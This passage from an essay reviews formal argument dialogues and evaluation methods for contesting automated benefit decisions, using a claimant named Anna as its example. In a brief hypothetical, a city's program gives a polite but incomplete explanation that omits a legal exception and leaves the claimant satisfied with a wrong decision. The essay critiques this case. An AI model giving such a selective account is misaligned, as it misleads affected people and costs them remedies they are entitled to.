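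*An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) notes that speakers leave out some premises to keep them from being examined. The program should therefore be able to add missing premises, but it should mark them as its own additions and treat them as assumptions. Anna could then reject a premise that the program had wrongly attributed to her, or ask "why?" about one that the city had preferred not to mention.

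Some false premises will come from Anna. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* warns that a model may accept a layperson's mistaken idea of the law and base its answer on it. If Anna asks how to reapply, "since a missing form always ends the benefit", a program that accepts her premise would help her reapply, when it should tell her about the exception for claimants who are not at fault.

Having a second model check the translation can help a lot. *CAF-Gen* (2026) turns written arguments into the format of Carneades, the system that weighs arguments under different standards of proof. When a reviewing agent sent faulty versions back for correction, the acceptance rate rose from 34.6% to 91.3%. But a reviewing agent has only Anna's words to check against, and if these are ambiguous, only she knows what she meant.

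Mirsky and colleagues therefore recommend letting users correct the extracted premises and the relations between them. But if the program asked Anna to confirm every sentence, she would soon be clicking "yes" without reading. To ask fewer questions, the formal component could calculate the result under each plausible reading of a sentence. The program would then ask her only when the readings lead to different winners or commit her to something she might later regret. It should always ask before recording that she has conceded the case.

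## How are such dialogues evaluated?

Researchers can evaluate a dialogue game by proving properties of its rules, replaying real disputes under them, studying its users, or checking the decisions it produces. A game can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. For example, a program may record a user's words correctly and still lead the user to a wrong result.

| Test | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
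|---|---|---|
| Proofs about the rules | Every dialogue that follows the rules has a certain property | Whether people can play well under them |
| Replaying real disputes | The moves can express what people argued | Whether people would choose to argue this way |
| Experiments with users | Users understand more or feel more fairly treated | Whether the decision was right |
| Checking decisions | Wrong decisions change and sound ones stand | Which part of the dialogue made the difference |

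The tent case belongs in the second row, since Prakken's game captured the arguments fairly well but not Dutch procedure.

### Properties of the rules

A persuasion game should help people resolve a disagreement fairly and effectively. Prakken considers this too vague to prove, so designers have to break it down into narrower properties. In 2006 he found that researchers had defined many games but proved little about them.

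One such property is termination, which means no dialogue can go on forever. Designers can generally prove it only if players must take their premises from a fixed stock, such as the context or what they already believe. Otherwise the city can answer every reason with another "why?". But a fixed stock would stop Anna from using a document she finds halfway through the dialogue. A limit on the number of moves would also guarantee termination, but it would favour whoever speaks last, because an unanswered question puts the questioner ahead.

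Fairness is harder to define. Giving both sides the same moves is not enough when one of them has the file and a legal department. Prakken mentions a property that could serve as a minimum. If the participants' initial beliefs jointly support a claim, the rules should allow at least one dialogue that ends with everyone committed to it. Without this property, Anna and the city might be unable to agree on the right answer however well they argued. Even with it, Anna gains little if the shortest such dialogue takes 40 moves, so designers should also consider its length. Researchers have used automated tools to calculate minimum lengths of this kind for some protocols.

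Relevance is easier to guarantee, because a protocol can simply forbid any attack that does not change who is winning.

### The cost of choosing what to say

Choosing a good move can be much harder than checking whether it is allowed. In *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete*, Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2013) study a game in which both players know the facts but each has some private rules for drawing conclusions from them. A rule becomes public once a player uses it. If two arguments conflict and neither is stronger, neither conclusion follows. When both players know all the rules, a single calculation settles the dispute.

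With private rules, a player can lose by saying too much. In an example that Governatori and colleagues borrow, the police find a murder suspect's ID card near the scene, and he says somebody stole it. He adds that he was at a certain facility at the time, and the prosecutor replies that nobody can enter that facility without an ID card.

One of their abstract examples has the same structure as the following version of Anna's dispute. Both sides know that she has a receipt, that a neighbour carried her envelope to the post office, and that the city's handbook makes claimants answer for their helpers. She has two arguments that the missing form is not her fault:

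- She has a receipt for the envelope.
- The neighbour carried the envelope, so he was responsible for the form.

The city has two private rules. Anyone responsible for a claimant's form counts as her helper, and under the handbook, if a claimant has a helper, a lost form is the claimant's fault. If Anna uses only her first argument, she wins, because nobody has established that the neighbour was responsible. If she adds the second, the city can use it to argue that she is at fault. Her conclusion and the city's then block each other, so she fails to prove her case.

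In another example, the player wins only if she uses every rule she has, so neither saying as little as possible nor saying everything is a safe policy.

Governatori and colleagues prove that deciding which rules to play in a turn is NP-complete, even when a computer can quickly check whether a given choice succeeds. No known method is guaranteed to solve NP-complete problems efficiently as they grow. The obvious method is to try every combination of the *n* private rules. There are 2ⁿ combinations, which is 1,024 for 10 rules, about a million for 20, and more than 10¹⁸ for 60.

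This matters little for a dispute of Anna's size. She is unlikely to have more than 15 rules to choose from, and a computer could try all 32,768 combinations almost instantly. Her real difficulty is that she does not know the city's private rules, and computation cannot reveal them.

The result does point to a fairness problem, though. The city's program could run this search before every reply, while Anna would have to guess. The search might show, for example, that the program should not mention the lost letters. A duty to disclose the file would help her more than a faster algorithm would.

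### Scoring a finished dialogue

Two dialogues that follow the same rules can differ greatly in quality. Researchers in Toulouse have proposed measures of quality that an outside observer can calculate after a persuasion dialogue ends.

| Argument | Speaker | What it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A: The city should stop the benefit, since no form is on file | City | Nothing |
| B: Anna posted the form and has a receipt | Anna | A |
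| C: The receipt is not genuine | City | B |
| D: The post office has a record of it | Anna | C |
| E: Her child was in hospital that week, so the missing form is not her fault | Anna | A |
| F: Other cities stop benefits for six months | City | Nothing |

An argument is relevant if a chain of attacks connects it to the argument under discussion, whichever way the attacks point. In this example, the argument under discussion is A, so all six arguments except F are relevant.

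An argument is decisive if removing it would change whether A stands. B and D would both be decisive without E, because A would stand if either were missing. With E, no argument is decisive, because Anna can lose any one of hers and still defeat A. E strengthens her case but reduces the share of decisive arguments to zero. A city that judged its dialogues by this share would rate a dialogue lower because the claimant had two good arguments.

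Aggressiveness is the share of a speaker's arguments that attack the other side's arguments. All three of Anna's arguments attack the city's, while one of the city's three attacks hers. She looks three times as aggressive only because the city made the decision and she has to attack it.

The contribution measure seems more useful. The observer gives each argument a weight and calculates each speaker's share of the total, counting repeated arguments only once. In one of the researchers' examples, one speaker makes 49 of the 50 moves but keeps repeating an argument of weight 1, while the other makes a single argument of weight 30. The first speaker's contribution is therefore 1/31. The measure would expose a program that wins by repeating itself, but the result depends heavily on who sets the weights.

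Other measures track how much a speaker borrows from the other side's statements and how often a speaker's own statements conflict. The second would count against a city that contradicted itself about the form, but also against an official who changed his mind after hearing Anna's evidence. The researchers accept that such a change can be constructive.

They also extract a concise version of the dialogue that leads to the same result, and consider a dialogue better the closer it is to this version. That makes sense for someone who reads the record later, but Anna may have needed the detours to discover that the rule had an exception.

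### What people make of argument-based explanations

Formal measures rest on the assumption that people's judgments of arguments roughly match the framework's results, and experiments partly support this. In a study of twelve small frameworks, the grounded semantics was one of the two best predictors of which arguments people accepted. People also tend to accept an argument again once somebody has defeated its attacker, but with less confidence than before. So if the city questions Anna's receipt and the post office confirms it, the receipt may still seem weaker than if nobody had questioned it. A groundless challenge could therefore do lasting harm to her argument, even though the grounded semantics would fully restore it.

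Researchers have also tested which arguments people choose as explanations. In *Related Explanations in Formal Argumentation, an Empirical Study*, participants picked arguments from a framework to explain another argument in it. Their choices fitted the idea that a chain of attacks should connect the explanation to what it explains. *Relevant Explanations in Formal Argumentation, an Empirical Study*, an Utrecht thesis with 127 participants, found that people preferred small explanations of direct defenders, which are arguments that attack an attacker. The difficulty of the task may have influenced this result.

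By this standard, "Anna's receipt is not genuine" would be a good explanation of why the city's argument stands. It is short and easy to follow, but it leaves out whatever reason the city has for doubting the receipt, which is what Anna needs to attack.

Plausibility can mislead in a similar way. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2022) designed argument-based explanations for a text classifier because the standard ones ignored relations among its features and people found them hardly plausible. Making explanations more plausible is sensible as long as they still reflect how the classifier works. But if Anna's postcode affected her benefits decision, the office could make its explanation more plausible and less accurate by leaving the postcode out.

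There is little evidence about users of AF-CBA, the method that uses training data as precedents in arguments. *Unboxing the Black Box using Case-Based Argumentation*, another Utrecht thesis, put case-based justification into practice and examined whether such a system could replace or monitor an opaque model. The results of its user experiment only weakly suggested that monitoring might work.

Later studies have mostly measured the explanations themselves instead of testing them on readers. For example, Peters and colleagues compared the size of AF-CBA's winning strategies with the size of decision trees on four data sets.

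| | AF-CBA | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Average depth | 1.2–2.8 | 4.9–14.6 |
| Greatest depth | 3 | 35 |
| Average number of branches | 1.0–79.5 | 38–1,993 |

The comparison of depth is reasonable, but the last row makes AF-CBA look better than it should. A decision tree's branches cover every possible case, and understanding one decision requires following only one of them. An AF-CBA strategy concerns a single case, so Anna might have to read all its branches. On the COMPAS data, the average strategy had more than 70 branches, and the largest had 1,093. Peters and colleagues use size only as a stand-in for interpretability and call for a systematic user study.

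### Feeling fairly treated

Studies of perceived fairness look at the people affected by decisions. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, showed 267 people descriptions of an invented loan procedure. The descriptions varied in whether the loan was for a holiday or a home, and in whether the procedure included an explanation, human oversight and a right to contest the decision.

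| Feature | Effect on perceived fairness |
|---|---|
| Explanation | People rated the information they received as fairer |
| Right to contest | People rated the procedure as fairer |
| Human oversight | No clear effect on either rating |

Both ratings also predicted how fair people found the process overall. Whether the loan was for a home or a holiday made no clear difference.

Even with a right to contest, some people gave low ratings to how much say they had and how far they could influence the outcome. Human oversight may have made the process seem less consistent and more biased. Participants' comments also showed a tension between a standard procedure based on facts and one that considers personal circumstances. Anna's dispute has the same tension, since the city wants to treat claimants alike and she wants it to consider her child.

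Because the participants judged a description and never argued with anyone, they would presumably have valued the right to contest just as much if nobody at the bank ever read the objections. The study also cannot show which kind of appeal works best. Yurrita and colleagues note that an earlier experiment by Vaccaro and colleagues tried several appeal designs, none of which made people see the decisions as fairer.

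People generally prefer a human to review an algorithm's decision. In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) propose that this is because people want control over the result and expect a human to be easier to influence. In their online study, people with a greater desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. Anna may therefore want a human reviewer because she hopes to influence him, so her preference is poor evidence that his decisions would be more accurate.

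Interviews give a better idea of what people need in order to object. Yurrita and others asked 21 people who had rented out their homes about contesting decisions made with public AI systems. They wanted help making sense of a decision, support in contesting it, and clarity about who was responsible. A dialogue program could provide some of that help and support, but the city has to name the official responsible.

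### Satisfied with a wrong decision

Suppose Anna asks the city's program why her money has stopped. The program apologizes for the worry this must cause. It explains that claimants have to report extra income above 200 euros and that no form from her is on file. It adds that her payments will start again in three months and offers to remind her about the form next time. Anna thanks it and accepts the reminder.

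In a survey afterwards, the claimant rates the conversation five out of five. She also passes a short comprehension test, because she knows the limit, the reason for the decision and the date of her next payment. But the decision is wrong. The program never mentioned the exception for claimants who are not at fault, so she never mentioned the receipt in her kitchen drawer and does not plan to appeal.

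A different program might ask Anna what she did with the form, demand proof and question her closely about what was in the envelope. After 40 minutes it passes her evidence to an official, who finds the form in a pile of unscanned post and resumes her payments. Anna, who felt like a suspect, gives this program two out of five.

Users' satisfaction depends partly on tone and speed, and it can also depend on the result, since people tend to rate a process as fairer when the outcome favours them. A test of understanding covers only what its designers thought to ask, which may be only what the program said. Neither measure depends on the facts in dispute, such as whether a required form was in the envelope.

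*Evaluating XAI* reports an experiment on explanations of advice for managing diabetes. Explanations that stated a rule slightly improved users' understanding of the system, while explanations that gave examples did not. Both kinds seemed to persuade users to follow the advice even when it was wrong, and neither improved their performance on the task. These explanations were fixed. A dialogue could reduce the problem by letting users ask about what is missing, but it could also make it worse by letting the program keep trying to persuade them.

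### An experiment that would test the central claim

The main practical claim for formal dialogues is that they help people challenge wrong decisions without encouraging them to challenge sound ones. A direct test could give each participant eight invented benefit cases, four of them with a planted legal error. In one, the city might have copied an income of 45 euros as 450. In another, it might have ignored an exception or counted two months' income against a monthly limit. Two lawyers would have to agree beforehand on which decisions were wrong and why.

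The experimenters would assign participants at random to one of three groups.

| Group | What participants get |
|---|---|
| Formal dialogue | A program that must answer every "why?", keeps track of commitments and shows which attacks remain unanswered |
| Free chat | The same language model with the same file but no dialogue rules |
| Written explanation | A letter that sets out the reasons, the evidence and the whole rule, including its exceptions |

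All three groups would need access to the same information, and the program should have no information about which decisions contain errors. Participants would represent the claimant and have the claimant's documents. For each case, they would either accept the decision or challenge it and state what was wrong. A challenge to a flawed decision would count only if it identified the error.

Each participant would get two scores: H, the share of planted errors found, and F, the share of sound decisions challenged. Someone who found three of the four errors and challenged one of the four sound decisions would have H = 0.75 and F = 0.25. F is needed because a program could raise H just by making people suspicious. The difference H − F corrects for this, but it treats missing an error and challenging a sound decision as equally bad. Missing an error that costs a family its rent is probably worse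 than making an official reread a file, so the experimenters should report both scores.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose people in the free chat find half the errors, and the experimenters want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%. A standard formula gives about 385 flawed decisions per group, or just under 100 people if each person sees four. But one person's answers tend to resemble each other, and with a correlation of 0.2 between them, each group would need about 155 people.

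In a second stage, officials who did not know which group a challenge came from would decide whether to change the decision. This would show whether better objections led to better decisions, or whether officials rejected good and bad ones alike.

If the formal dialogue beat the letter but not the free chat, the benefit would come from conversation rather than the rules. If it raised H and F equally, it would only have made people more willing to complain. The experiment could record whether an objection about Anna's child reached an official, but it could not settle whether the child should outweigh fairness to taxpayers, because there is no agreed answer to score against.

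No published experiment seems to have made this comparison. In their COVID-19 debates, Rahman and colleagues measured whether people reached the right answer about scientific claims, but did not ask them to find a legal error. The diabetes experiment included wrong advice but no dialogue. Vasileiou and colleagues compared a structured dialogue with a single explanation, but did not test whether people could spot a wrong decision.
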